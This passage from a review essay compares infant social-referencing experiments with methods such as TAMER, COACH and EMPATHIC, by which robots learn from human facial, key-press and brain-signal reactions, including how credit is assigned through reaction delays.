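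The few studies that varied the threat instead support the explanation that infants look to adults for comfort. Infants looked to adults more at a steep visual cliff than at a shallow one, and more after a toy dog had barked than before. Ehli and colleagues suggest that infants look for information when a situation is merely puzzling and for comfort when it is alarming. At the time of their review, nobody had tested this by varying familiarity and threat together.

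The dispute weakens the two-object experiments less than it might seem to. A wish for comfort could explain why an infant looks up at an adult, but not why the infant then avoids one toy and plays with another. In Mumme and Fernald's experiment, the actor appeared only in a recording and so couldn't comfort the infants.

The idea that infants catch an adult's fear has a similar difficulty. If a fearful face made everything seem worse, infants should avoid familiar toys as well as strange ones. But Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, cite earlier work in which another person's emotional message typically did not change how children treated familiar, unambiguous things. Infants may still catch some of the feeling, since Mumme, Fernald and Herrera (1996) found some signs of more negative feeling in infants who had seen a negative display. An infant can become a little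 upset and also learn which toy the adult disliked.

A second toy doesn't rule out every simple explanation. An infant might follow an adult's gaze to a toy, catch the adult's fear while looking at it, and afterwards feel uneasy about that toy in particular. It would then avoid the target and play happily with the distractor without understanding that the adult's fear was about anything. Phillips and colleagues mention an argument by Butterworth that makes the first step plausible. He thinks that until about 18 months, infants follow another person's gaze simply by tracing the line of sight to whatever it meets.

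This is a serious objection for someone who wants to know how infants understand minds, but it matters less for what the infant has learned about the toys. By the criterion in *Emotions without objects*, the infant's unease does have an object, since it changes only how the infant treats that toy. The shortcut would go wrong only when the infant was looking at something else as the adult reacted. The second experiment by Moses and colleagues is important for this reason, because the infants actively checked what the adult meant instead of assuming the reaction was about whatever was in front of them.

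### Actions, hidden objects and things that are new to someone else

The same logic works for reactions to actions if the experimenter keeps the object constant. In one experiment, 42 infants aged 18 months watched an adult perform two different actions on the same object, one with a positive expression and one with a negative expression. Over four rounds with different objects, the first action the infants copied was more often the one the adult had enjoyed.

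If the infants had attached the reactions to the object, they would have had no basis for choosing between the actions. They also took equally long to touch the object whether they went on to copy the action the adult had enjoyed or the one the adult had disliked, so there was no sign that the disliked action had made them wary of the object. Infants performed the enjoyed action more often than they had beforehand, but how often they performed the disliked action did not change. With toys, the negative reactions had produced most of the effect. Perhaps a frown is most useful to an infant deciding whether to approach something, and a smile when it is deciding what to do with something it is already holding.

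Wu and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants use more than the valence of a reaction. In their study, as Smith-Flores and Feigenson describe it, infants of 12 to 17 months watched an experimenter look into a box and say either "Mmmm!" or "Awww!". The infants then reached in and found a toy strawberry or a toy puppy. Those who found the puppy searched longer if they had heard "Mmmm!", and those who found the strawberry searched longer if they had heard "Awww!". In these mismatched cases, the infants seem to have reasoned that the experimenter had seen something else.

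Both sounds are positive, so a learner that recorded only how pleased the experimenter was would have searched equally in all four cases. The infants apparently knew that people say "Mmmm!" in response to something tasty and "Awww!" in response to something sweet-natured and furry. This is an example of Kenny's formal object, because the kind of pleasure limited what the pleasure could be about.

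Smith-Flores and Feigenson removed even this clue in their experiments. Sixteen children with an average age of 26 months watched an experimenter peer into a box and react twice, three seconds apart. Sometimes the reactions matched ("Yay! Wow!") and sometimes they clashed ("Yay! Yuck!"). The experimenter took one object out without showing it to the child, then let the child search the box. Children searched longer after clashing reactions, as if they had concluded that one object was unlikely to provoke both and that another must still be in the box.

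Children of 20 months did not infer from two clashing emotional reactions that the reactions were about two different things. They did make this inference from clashing words ("A blick! A fep!"), so they could do the searching task. Inferring a second thing from the reactions is apparently harder than connecting a reaction to a visible toy, which much younger infants can do.

Infants can sometimes work out what an adult is reacting to from what they know about the adult. Tomasello and Haberl (2003) had infants of 12 and 18 months play with an adult and two new toys. While the adult was out of the room, the infant played with a third toy. When she came back, she looked at all three toys together on a tray, exclaimed excitedly about "that one", and asked for it.

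By then none of the three toys was new to the infant, and the adult looked at all of them. At both ages, infants could still identify the toy that was new to her. To do so, they had to remember what she had missed and assume that people are more likely to be excited by something new.

### One person's taste or the object's worth

An infant who has correctly linked an adult's disgust to a particular food still has to decide whether the food is bad or the adult just doesn't like it. Repacholi and Gopnik studied this with Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli in 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. They expected the children to prefer the crackers.

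Each child first had 45 seconds to try both foods. The experimenter then tasted each one, acting delighted with one and disgusted by the other for about ten seconds each. She pretended to like the crackers for about half of the children and the broccoli for the rest. She then held out her hand, palm up, exactly midway between the two bowls and asked the child to give her some. Neither her hand nor her gaze indicated which food she meant.

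The two conditions were necessary because a child can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For a child who prefers crackers, three simple policies would have these results:

| What the child gives | Experimenter liked crackers | Experimenter liked broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| The food the child likes | Crackers (right) | Crackers (wrong) |
| The food the child wants to get rid of | Broccoli (wrong) | Broccoli (right) |
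| The food the experimenter liked | Crackers (right) | Broccoli (right) |

The 14-month-olds offered the experimenter whichever food they preferred themselves. The 18-month-olds gave her the food she had liked, even when they disliked it. Repacholi and Gopnik took this as the first evidence that children so young understand something about how desires vary from person to person. Smith-Flores and Feigenson are somewhat cautious about the result, citing later work by Ruffman and colleagues (2018) that weighs against it.

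Even if the result holds, it doesn't show whether children treat a reaction as specific to the person who had it. A child who hands over broccoli has understood that the experimenter's reaction predicts what the experimenter wants, but she might expect other people to want broccoli too. To test this, someone else has to ask for the food.

In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013) showed 18-month-old infants an adult reacting positively to one object and negatively to another. The adult first addressed some of the infants, using cues such as eye contact and a greeting, but gave the others no sign that the display was for them. Infants who had been addressed expected other people to want the object the adult preferred, while the others took the display to show only what that adult liked.

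Smith-Flores and Feigenson found something compatible with this in slightly older children. When one person said "Yay!" into the box and another said "Yuck!", the children did not search as though there must be a second object. They may have realised that two people can disagree about the same thing. But this was a null result from 16 children, who might also have been distracted by following two adults.

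Egyed, Király and Gergely's result is relevant to whether a robot should bring the person at the table another cup or take the cup out of use. Implicit feedback resembles the display that the adult did not address to the infant. A robot that copied the infants would treat a private grimace as evidence of that person's taste, and a grimace aimed at the robot as a warning about the cup for everybody. This is a reasonable default, but it could fail with a leaking cup, because people don't always direct their reaction at someone when tea spills on them, and the robot would then mistake the leak for a matter of taste.

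## How does timing show which action a reaction refers to?

The adults in the infant experiments mostly reacted to one thing at a time and then waited to see what the infant did. A working robot keeps acting while a person reacts. If it makes a decision every 0.3 seconds, it has probably made two or three more by the time the person's face changes, and the person could be frowning at any of them. Engineers use the term credit assignment for deciding how much of a piece of feedback belongs to each earlier action or feature.

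The simplest clue is the delay between an action and the reaction to it. People need time to notice an event and respond, so a system can count back about that long from the reaction to find the action it probably refers to.

### Counting back from the reaction

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a learning framework built on this idea. A TAMER agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$, which estimates the feedback a trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An attentive trainer can weigh an action's long-term effects before responding, so the agent only has to search the last second or so of its history for the action that the feedback refers to.

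In slow tasks, it is easy to tell which action a reaction refers to. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement separately. But their simulated car, which had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions.

For fast tasks, TAMER uses a probability density $f$ over reaction delays. If an action began $b$ seconds before the reaction and ended $e$ seconds before it, its credit is

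$$c=\int_{e}^{b} f(x)\,dx$$

Each recent action's credit is the probability that the reaction was about that action, assuming it was about exactly one. The credits for all recent actions add up to 1.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen lowers a cup, lets go of it and draws its arm back, with each action taking 0.3 seconds. The person frowns just as the arm stops. If every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is equally likely, the density is $1/0.6$ over that range and zero elsewhere. Drawing back covers delays from 0 to 0.3 seconds, but only those from 0.2 to 0.3 are possible, so its credit is $0.1/0.6=1/6$. Letting go gets $0.3/0.6=1/2$, and lowering the cup gets $0.2/0.6=1/3$.

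MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used this density when they ran TAMER on a real robot. Knox and Stone used a narrower one for the car, from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used a much wider one, from 0.2 to 4 seconds, for an agent that learned an Atari bowling game. The same frown in the kitchen would have a different meaning under each:

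| Assumed delay | Source | Drawing back | Letting go | Lowering the cup | Anything earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 s | Knox and Stone | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 s | MacGlashan and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 4 s | Warnell and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The uncertainty about which action a reaction refers to comes from how much the delay varies compared with the length of an action. If people always took exactly four seconds to frown, a robot could subtract four seconds and find the right action every time. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a spread of 0.6 seconds covered about 18 actions, and each received roughly 1/18 of the credit.

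Nobody measured these densities for facial reactions. Knox and Stone assume that trainers can't respond in under 0.2 seconds, citing a study of response times in visual searches. Facial reactions may have different delays from deliberate key presses.

### What the learner does with the credits

In TAMER, the predicted feedback is the credit-weighted sum of the estimates for the recent actions. For the frown, which counts as $-1$, the learner therefore adjusts its estimates until

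$$\tfrac{1}{6}\hat H(\text{draw back})+\tfrac{1}{2}\hat H(\text{let go})+\tfrac{1}{3}\hat H(\text{lower})=-1$$

If all three estimates start at zero and the learner changes each in proportion to its credit, a single frown lowers them to about $-0.43$, $-1.29$ and $-0.86$, with the largest drop for letting go.

Warnell and colleagues calculate the credits in the same way but use them differently. Their learner minimises

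$$c\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

for each recent action separately, where $h$ is the feedback. They think this better reflects the idea that a trainer's feedback applies to individual actions. After one frown, however, each of the three terms is smallest when its own estimate is $-1$, so the learner moves towards blaming all three actions fully. The credits determine how much this frown will count against later reactions. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action, the best estimate is the credit-weighted average of all the feedback that action has received.

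Say the robot later hands over a spoon and draws its arm back, and the person smiles at a moment that gives drawing back a credit of 1/2. Its best estimate becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{6}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(+1)}{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{2}}=0.5$$

Drawing back now has a good estimated value, while letting go of the cup is still at $-1$. The delay density alone could not have separated them this far. The learner also needed examples of one action without the other, as it had with the cup and the plate. If the robot always lowers, lets go and draws back in the same order, and always gets a frown, the credits reflect little more than the designer's guess about reaction times.

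A wrong guess about the delay can hurt learning, as it did in a bowling task. Warnell and colleagues tested their wide density with nine trainers, and a gamma density that Knox and Stone had used as an illustration with eight. The gamma density rises quickly, tails off, and puts only about 1 per cent of its weight on delays of more than two seconds. Agents learned better with the wide density. Trainers tended to wait until they could count the fallen pins, so their feedback usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin it referred to.

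The delay here is the time the ball takes to roll plus the time the person takes to respond to the result. The rolling time depends on the game rather than on human reflexes, so a density that suits bowling could be badly wrong for cups. The wide density is safe, but at about 20 frames per second it gives some credit to roughly 76 frames, most of which show a ball rolling while the agent does nothing of interest.

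Even so, after 15 minutes of training, six of the nine trainers had produced an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in that time. But it also used a simple linear model of the trainer's feedback instead of a deep neural network, which Warnell and colleagues consider the likely reason it failed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the two ways of using credits.

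### Feedback on a change in behaviour

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. On the first two of three trips, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the trainer's group. On the third, it took the same passable route for all groups, avoiding the forbidden cells but going farther than necessary.

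People rated the first step of that third trip on a scale from $-50$ to $50$. The average was 9.8 among those who had seen a bad dog, $-18.3$ among those who had seen a passable one, and $-10.8$ among those who had seen a good one. The software asked for a rating after each move, so it was clear that everyone was reacting to the same step, but the sign of the average still depended on what the dog had done before.

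This result is why MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, mentioned earlier, treats feedback as an advantage. In symbols, the advantage is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it behaves as usual, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Suppose dropping a cup is worth 1, setting it down normally is worth 2, and setting it down gently is worth 3. For a robot that nearly always drops cups, setting one down normally has an advantage of about $2-1=1$. Once the robot has learned to be gentle, the same action has an advantage of about $2-3=-1$. A frown at that action would then mean "worse than you usually do", and a robot that took it to mean that setting cups down normally is bad in itself might go back to dropping them.

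The COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm uses feedback $f$ to change the policy directly, without estimating the value of actions. Positive feedback makes an action more probable in the state where it was taken, and negative feedback makes it less probable.

To deal with timing, COACH first counts back a fixed delay of $d$ steps. It then uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with time:

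$$e\leftarrow\lambda e+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{t-d}\mid s_{t-d}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f e$$

The vector $\theta$ contains the numbers that define the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient term is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the delayed action more probable. At each step, everything already in the trace shrinks by the factor $\lambda$, so feedback affects recent actions more than older ones.

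MacGlashan and colleagues set $d$ to 6 steps, about 0.2 seconds, and used two traces. For feedback of $+1$ or $-1$, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit in a little under half a second. For a special reward of $+4$, they set $\lambda$ to 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70 per cent of its share. Every behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a $+4$ in effect applied to everything the robot had done so far.

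TAMER's credits add up to 1 because the feedback is assumed to be about one action, and the agent doesn't know which. An eligibility trace instead treats the feedback as a comment on a whole stretch of behaviour, and does not divide a fixed amount of credit among the actions. The trainer chooses the length of the stretch by choosing which reward to give.

In one test, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave a reward of $+4$ that applied to the turning, driving and stopping along the way. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones, and it could lose what it had learned. For example, after many quick rewards for staying still, one more reward made the robot drive off, because $+1$ was less than the large total its model predicted. These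 demonstrations are useful, but one of the researchers did the training, and the paper reports no scores.

Later work qualifies COACH's claims. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when people do give feedback as advantage, and proposed a variant that provably converges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combined COACH with deep learning. This version needed a delay of just over one second, compared with 0.2 seconds in the original, and the paper describes the delay as specific to the trainer and the task.

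Facial expressions have no equivalent of COACH's $+4$ button. People smile more broadly at some things than at others, but a broad smile could mean either that the last action was excellent or that the last two minutes were good. COACH depends on the trainer having learned to distinguish the two.

### Faces in place of keys

In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues studied how delayed and missing reactions affect a learner. Most of their experiments used simulated observers, which gave $+1$ when the agent moved closer to its goal and $-1$ otherwise. The feedback came immediately 30 per cent of the time, one step late 60 per cent and two steps late 10 per cent. The learners that modelled delay assumed, wrongly by design, that all three delays were equally likely.

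The DQN-TAMER study compared four agents in a maze and in a taxi game. One learned only from the game's rewards, and another added the observer's feedback to those rewards. The third, Deep TAMER, learned only from the observer's feedback. The fourth, DQN-TAMER, estimated long-term game reward and human feedback separately, then chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. It relied less on the human feedback estimate as training went on.

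In the maze, adding feedback directly to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate. When it was delayed, the agent did about as well as one with no observer. The observer's judgements were just as accurate as before, so the agent lost the benefit by attaching them to the wrong moves. DQN-TAMER was the most robust of the four methods. It presumably worked even with the wrong delay density because its window always included the right move, while the other moves in the window changed from one reaction to the next.

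DQN-TAMER could also learn from the game's rewards, which didn't depend on anyone's reaction time. Deep TAMER, which couldn't use those rewards, did particularly badly when feedback was infrequent, and its progress seems to have stalled when the observer left after 30 episodes.

Arakawa and colleagues then put a small robot car in a physical maze and pointed a camera at a person's face. Software sorted the person's expressions into eight categories. Happiness counted as $+1$, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as $-1$. The software got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time. They report that the car learned well anyway, and show this in a video. They give no scores and don't compare the car with one that ignored the face.

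The car could plausibly still learn despite those errors. If 15 per cent of the signs flip at random, the average feedback for a good move falls from 1 to $0.85-0.15=0.70$, which is still positive. Errors about which action a reaction refers to are harder to overcome, because they needn't be random. If the car always stops after a bad turn and the person always frowns as it stops, a badly chosen delay will cause the car to attribute the frown to the stop every time.

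Li and colleagues tested faces on a far larger scale. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and 498 of them provided usable data. All of them trained the agent with two keys while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers falsely told one group that their expressions would also train the agent, and showed a second group a leaderboard comparing them with their family or friends. A third group had both, and a control group had neither.

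A neural network then watched two-second clips of faces and predicted whether the person had pressed the positive or the negative key. The researchers always tested it on people it had not seen in training:

| Group | Correct predictions | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 50% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% | 51% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 50% |
| Both | 78% | 51% |

These differences from chance are reliable because they are based on over 200,000 key presses. The control group's 66 per cent is the most relevant figure for implicit feedback, because those visitors had no reason to perform for the camera, though they knew they were teaching. Both instructions and competition made faces more expressive.

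But each clip ran from one second before a key press to one second after it, so the key press already marked when the person was reacting. The network only had to determine whether the reaction was positive or negative. Without key presses, a robot would have to pick out the reactions from long videos in which people also squint, talk and chew gum. Li and colleagues discarded some recordings because people were talking or chewing gum.

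They also estimated how well an agent would learn from the predicted signs by replaying each recorded training session with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. For comparison, they tested random signs and perfectly correct ones. In the first three groups, the agent scored only slightly higher with predicted signs than with random ones. In the group with both instructions and a leaderboard, it scored about 10 with predicted signs, compared with about 20 with perfect ones.

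All the agents' scores rose early and then fell, apparently because trainers moved on to harder tricks, such as collecting mushrooms, that earned no points. Agents learning from the original key presses recovered, but those learning from perfect signs did not. The original feedback included TAMER's credit weights and added together repeated presses, and the signs lacked both kinds of information. Even a perfect reader of smiles and frowns would therefore have lost information that the agent needed, although the experiment can't show how much of it was about timing and how much about strength.

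The replay was also easier than a live test in one way, because the recorded agent had learned from real key presses and so kept getting into situations that a competent agent would reach. The same fact made it harder in another way, since nobody was there to correct the mistakes that the face-trained agent would have made.

### Brain signals

If the delay hardly varied, the density would be a narrow spike and each reaction would be assigned to a single action. Error-related potentials come close to this. They are electrical signals that the brain produces when it perceives an error, typically within a fraction of a second, and that scalp electrodes can record. The simulated robot arm described earlier, which learned from decoded brain responses, relied on these signals.

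With such a fast response, the system can start from the event instead of starting from a reaction and searching for the action that matches it. It has a record of when the robot let go of the cup, so it can check the short stretch of recording that follows for signs that the person perceived an error. This works best when the event has a clear beginning. When an arm drifts gradually towards a laptop, there is no obvious moment at which the error starts, and two observers may well notice it at different times.

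At the other extreme, the signal from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) lags by 5 to 7 seconds. fNIRS uses infrared light to measure changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a bird dodging pipes. They argue that fNIRS tolerates movement better than scalp electrodes, whose signals they describe as fleeting and easily disturbed.

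In the watching condition, the agent began by playing well but could switch at some point to playing badly, which it then did until the attempt ended. The researchers trained classifiers on windows mostly 5 to 7 seconds long. The average F1 score, which combines the share of bad stretches a classifier detects with the share of its detections that are correct, was 67 per cent for telling good play from bad and 46 per cent for telling apart three levels of play. Calibrating on a small amount of data from the person being observed helped considerably.

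These classifiers detect that the last several seconds have gone badly. The experiment didn't test whether they could find the action responsible, which was hardly necessary because bad play continued to the end of the attempt. Santaniello and colleagues note that fNIRS can track sustained states such as workload and attention. That makes it better suited to detecting a stretch of bad play than to picking out one movement of an arm. They have not yet used the signal to train an agent.

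### Reactions that come early, late or together

People often react to what they expect to happen. Someone watching the robot swing a full cup towards a laptop will wince during the swing, before any spill. Warnell and colleagues' scheme gives zero credit to actions that start after the feedback, so the wince counts against the swing and not a later spill. This is useful if swinging the cup leads to spills. But suppose the robot reaches into a drawer, and the person winces because it seems about to pick up a knife. If it picks up a spoon instead, it still learns not to reach into the drawer, even though the event the person reacted to never happened.

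Other people wait before reacting. The bowling trainers waited for a result, and a patient person may let several clumsy movements pass before frowning at the fourth. A system that counts back half a second would attribute the frown almost entirely to the fourth movement, although the first three contributed as much.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, treat the decision to step in as evidence in its own right. In their study, people physically corrected a robot arm when they thought it was failing or about to fail. The researchers trained a model to predict when a correction would come, given the arm's path and a possible goal, using features such as how far the arm had strayed from a natural path and how close it was to the goal. They then ran the model in reverse:

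$$P(g\mid t_c,\xi)\;\propto\;P(t_c\mid g,\xi)$$

where $g$ is a possible goal, $t_c$ is the time of the correction and $\xi$ is the path the robot had planned. To take invented numbers, suppose the arm is carrying a cup to the table. If the person wants the cup in the sink, the chance of a correction at this moment is 0.30. If they want it on the table, the chance is 0.05. With no other evidence, the probability that they want it in the sink is $0.30/0.35$, or about 86 per cent.

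TAMER assumes the same distribution of reaction delays whatever the robot does. In Wang and colleagues' model, the expected time of a reaction depends on what the person wants and how the robot has moved so far, so the model can represent both anticipation and a slow build-up of annoyance. Timing improved early guesses about the person's goal, which were based on where people grasped the robot's arm and which way they first pushed it. It added little information about the finer details of what they wanted.

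The same group had found earlier that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. The delay therefore depends partly on what the person expects of the robot, and it may change as the robot improves. A grab is much easier to time than a frown, and it shows which way the person wants the arm to go.

Even precise timing can't show which of two simultaneous events a person is reacting to. If the phone rings just as the robot lets go of the cup, the reaction follows both events by the same delay. TAMER divides credit only among the agent's own actions, and because the credits must add up to 1, the robot's actions receive all of it even if the person was reacting to the phone. A designer could reserve part of the credit for events outside the robot's control, but the delay would not show how much to reserve.

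Knowing which moment prompted a reaction isn't enough to tell what the reaction was about. If a person frowns when a robot lets go of a cup, the robot may correctly trace the frown to that moment but learn to put cups down more softly, when the person only wanted a different cup.

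## Can a model trained on faces recover what each event is worth?

Learning from reactions is much easier if a record of the task shows what the agent touched and when. The system can then assume that a reaction is about that object, and only has to estimate from the face how good or bad the event was. Cui and colleagues tested this easier case in their EMPATHIC study, which they believed was the first attempt to train an agent on the reactions of people who had not been told to teach or react.

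### Giving people a stake in the task

In Cui and colleagues' formal problem, the person's hidden reward function stays the same, but their reaction to the same event may change as they learn what the agent tends to do. The agent needs to know how reactions relate to reward, but it can't learn this from the reactions alone because it never observes the reward.

EMPATHIC therefore has two stages. In the first, researchers choose a task whose rewards they know and pay people according to the agent's score, which should make them want the agent to earn those rewards. The researchers film these people watching the agent, label the film with the known rewards, and use it to train a reaction mapping, a model that estimates reward or a related quantity from a stretch of recorded reactions. In the second stage, someone watches an agent that has no access to the rewards, and the agent learns from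 the mapping's estimates instead.

The mapping's only input is the person's face and head movements. Cui and colleagues left out the task state and the agent's action so that they could use the same mapping for other tasks. This also keeps the network from ignoring the face. In the training task, the object determines the reward, so a network given the state and action could learn each object's reward from those alone. The drawback is that the mapping has to interpret a smile without information about what just happened.

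The training task, Robotaxi, is a game in which a taxi drives around a grid of 64 squares. It earns 6 for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock, loses 5 for hitting a parked car, and gets nothing otherwise. The map starts with two objects of each type. An object disappears when the taxi moves onto it, and another of the same type appears elsewhere two steps later.

The researchers deliberately made the taxi drive badly. After each hit, it chose at random among three policies, which aimed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It also had a one in ten chance of choosing again at every step, because the researchers thought that changes of plan would provoke more reactions. The random choice also meant that observers saw the taxi hit all three types of object, so the data could be used to distinguish between them, which would not be possible if two types were always hit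 together.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes. They started with $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease a taxi for each episode, and won or lost chips according to its score, then exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card at the end. They had also driven the taxi themselves beforehand, and they picked which vehicle to lease, although their choice affected only its appearance. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research but did not explain further.

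### What the faces showed

Before relying on a network, the six researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 observers, with the observer's face next to the game. Coloured blocks hid what the objects were, and the researcher had to rank the three colours by reward.

They scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. Three objects make three pairs, and $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a ranking with one pair reversed scores $1/3$, and random guessing averages 0.

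The six researchers who had designed the study averaged 0.209, which means they ordered about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That average could still be luck ($p=0.078$). The best researcher scored 0.569, or about 78 per cent of pairs, and this result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing six people. The worst scored below zero. So the faces contained enough information to rank the objects, but most of the researchers could not reliably extract it.

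While doing this, they noticed seven gestures that seemed to help: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of the group then marked when each gesture began and ended in the videos, without seeing the game.

Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often by about 1.5 seconds. Knox and Stone's narrow delay density for key presses ends at 0.6 seconds, so it would have missed most of these reactions. Across all gestures, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Observers could often see where the taxi was heading, so the early reactions may have anticipated the event. Some may have been late reactions to the previous event, since the comparison matched gestures to events only by time.

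Smiles made up a large share of the gestures, but they did not track good or bad events. A taxi that swerves around a passenger and hits a parked car is funny, even though the crash costs $5. A system that counts every happy face as $+1$, as Arakawa and colleagues' robot car did, would have learned little from these smiles. Cui and colleagues allow that the result could be specific to their game, but Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, also notes that people have smiled at robots' mistakes, where one might expect surprise or disapproval.

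Smiles were more useful in *Learning via social awareness* (2018), which used facial reactions to improve a program that draws sketches. In a pilot study, people's ratings of the sketches correlated with signs of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), while frowning was associated with lower ratings. Frowns therefore meant much the same thing in both studies, but the meaning of smiles differed. One possible reason is that the sketches people find amusing are often good ones, whereas the taxi is usually losing money when people find it amusing.

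A designer who sets a fixed value for a smile has to know in advance which of these situations the system will be in. With a learned mapping, that value can be learned from the training task. However, a mapping that learned from Robotaxi to ignore smiles would also ignore them when used to evaluate sketches.

### From a face to a reward

The reaction mapping uses measurements of the face and head rather than the video itself. Cui and colleagues took these measurements with existing software, OpenFace, at 30 frames per second. In each frame, it measured the head's position and angle, along with facial action units, which are coded muscle movements such as lowering the brow. The researchers subtracted a running average from the head measurements so that the camera's position wouldn't matter. They then measured how quickly the head was moving back and forth, which helps detect nods and shakes.

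Next, they merged consecutive frames into longer ones, keeping the highest value of each feature so that a brief twitch would not disappear, and gave the network 13 of these merged frames as input. The researchers had considered windows that began up to 2.8 seconds before the event, but the settings that worked best used a window that began with the event. The mapping therefore missed any wince that ended before the crash, although it could still detect one that lasted past it.

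From this input, the network estimated the probabilities that the event was worth 6, $-1$ or $-5$. The researchers trained it to predict the right value, with an extra penalty for getting the sign wrong. To get more out of a small dataset, they also trained it to reproduce the gestures they had marked by hand.

The researchers trained the network only on moments when the taxi hit something, so it had to choose among these three values but never had to detect whether an event had occurred. They also tried to train models to assess every step, for example by predicting the advantage of the taxi's action or whether the action was the best one available. On new data, none of these models did better than predicting the average.

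Cui and colleagues suspect that the faces changed too slowly. Consecutive steps come with nearly the same stretch of video, but one might be a good move and the next a bad one, so the network has to produce different outputs from almost identical inputs. Hits are easier because several uneventful steps usually separate them. This is the credit assignment problem again, and the successful version of EMPATHIC avoids it by using the game's record of when each event happened.

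### From rewards to a ranking

Suppose the taxi has just hit a parked car. It knows what type of object it hit but not what that type is worth. It does know that the three types are worth 6, $-1$ and $-5$ in some order, which leaves six possible rankings. It updates its belief in each one with

$$P(m\mid q,x)\;\propto\;P(q\mid x,m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is a ranking, $x$ is the observer's reaction and $q$ is the event. To get $P(q\mid x,m)$, the taxi looks up what the ranking says the object is worth, and takes the probability that the network gave to that value.

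Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the taxi hits one object of each type:

| Object hit | Network's probability of +6 | Of −1 | Of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Roadblock | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Parked car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For the correct ranking, the product is $0.6\times0.4\times0.5=0.120$. For the ranking that swaps the roadblock and the parked car, it is $0.6\times0.3\times0.3=0.054$. The other four rankings have products between 0.012 and 0.030, and all six add up to 0.25. If the taxi initially considered all six rankings equally likely, it now assigns the correct one a probability of $0.120/0.25$, or 48 per cent, and the swapped one about 22 per cent. Together, the three reactions favour the correct ranking, even though none was clear on its own and the one to the roadblock gave almost no information.

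Cui and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that reactions are independent of the ranking, so that $P(x\mid m)=P(x)$. People's faces can still reflect what things are worth, as the study requires, because the assumption is only about the reaction before taking account of which object the taxi hit. If the taxi hits all three types equally often, then a third of the hits are worth 6, a third $-1$ and a third $-5$, whichever ranking is true. People will then make the same mixture of faces under every ranking.

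The assumption fails once the taxi starts acting on what it has learned. If it mostly chases parked cars, unhappy faces will be common if parked cars are worth $-5$ and rare if they are worth 6. Fortunately, the rule can still give the right answer. The taxi needs to know how probable the observer's face would be after an event worth $r$, and by Bayes' rule this is proportional to

$$\frac{g_r(x)}{p_r}$$

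where $g_r(x)$ is the network's probability for $r$, and $p_r$ is the share of events in the training data that were worth $r$. If the three shares are equal, dividing by them makes no difference, so the taxi can use the network's output as it is. The random driving in the recordings probably kept the shares fairly close.

Unequal shares would bias the network's predictions. If 60 per cent of the training events had been passengers, the network would tend to predict $+6$ whenever a face was hard to read. If a taxi then kept hitting parked cars in front of a blank-faced observer, it would learn a positive value for them.

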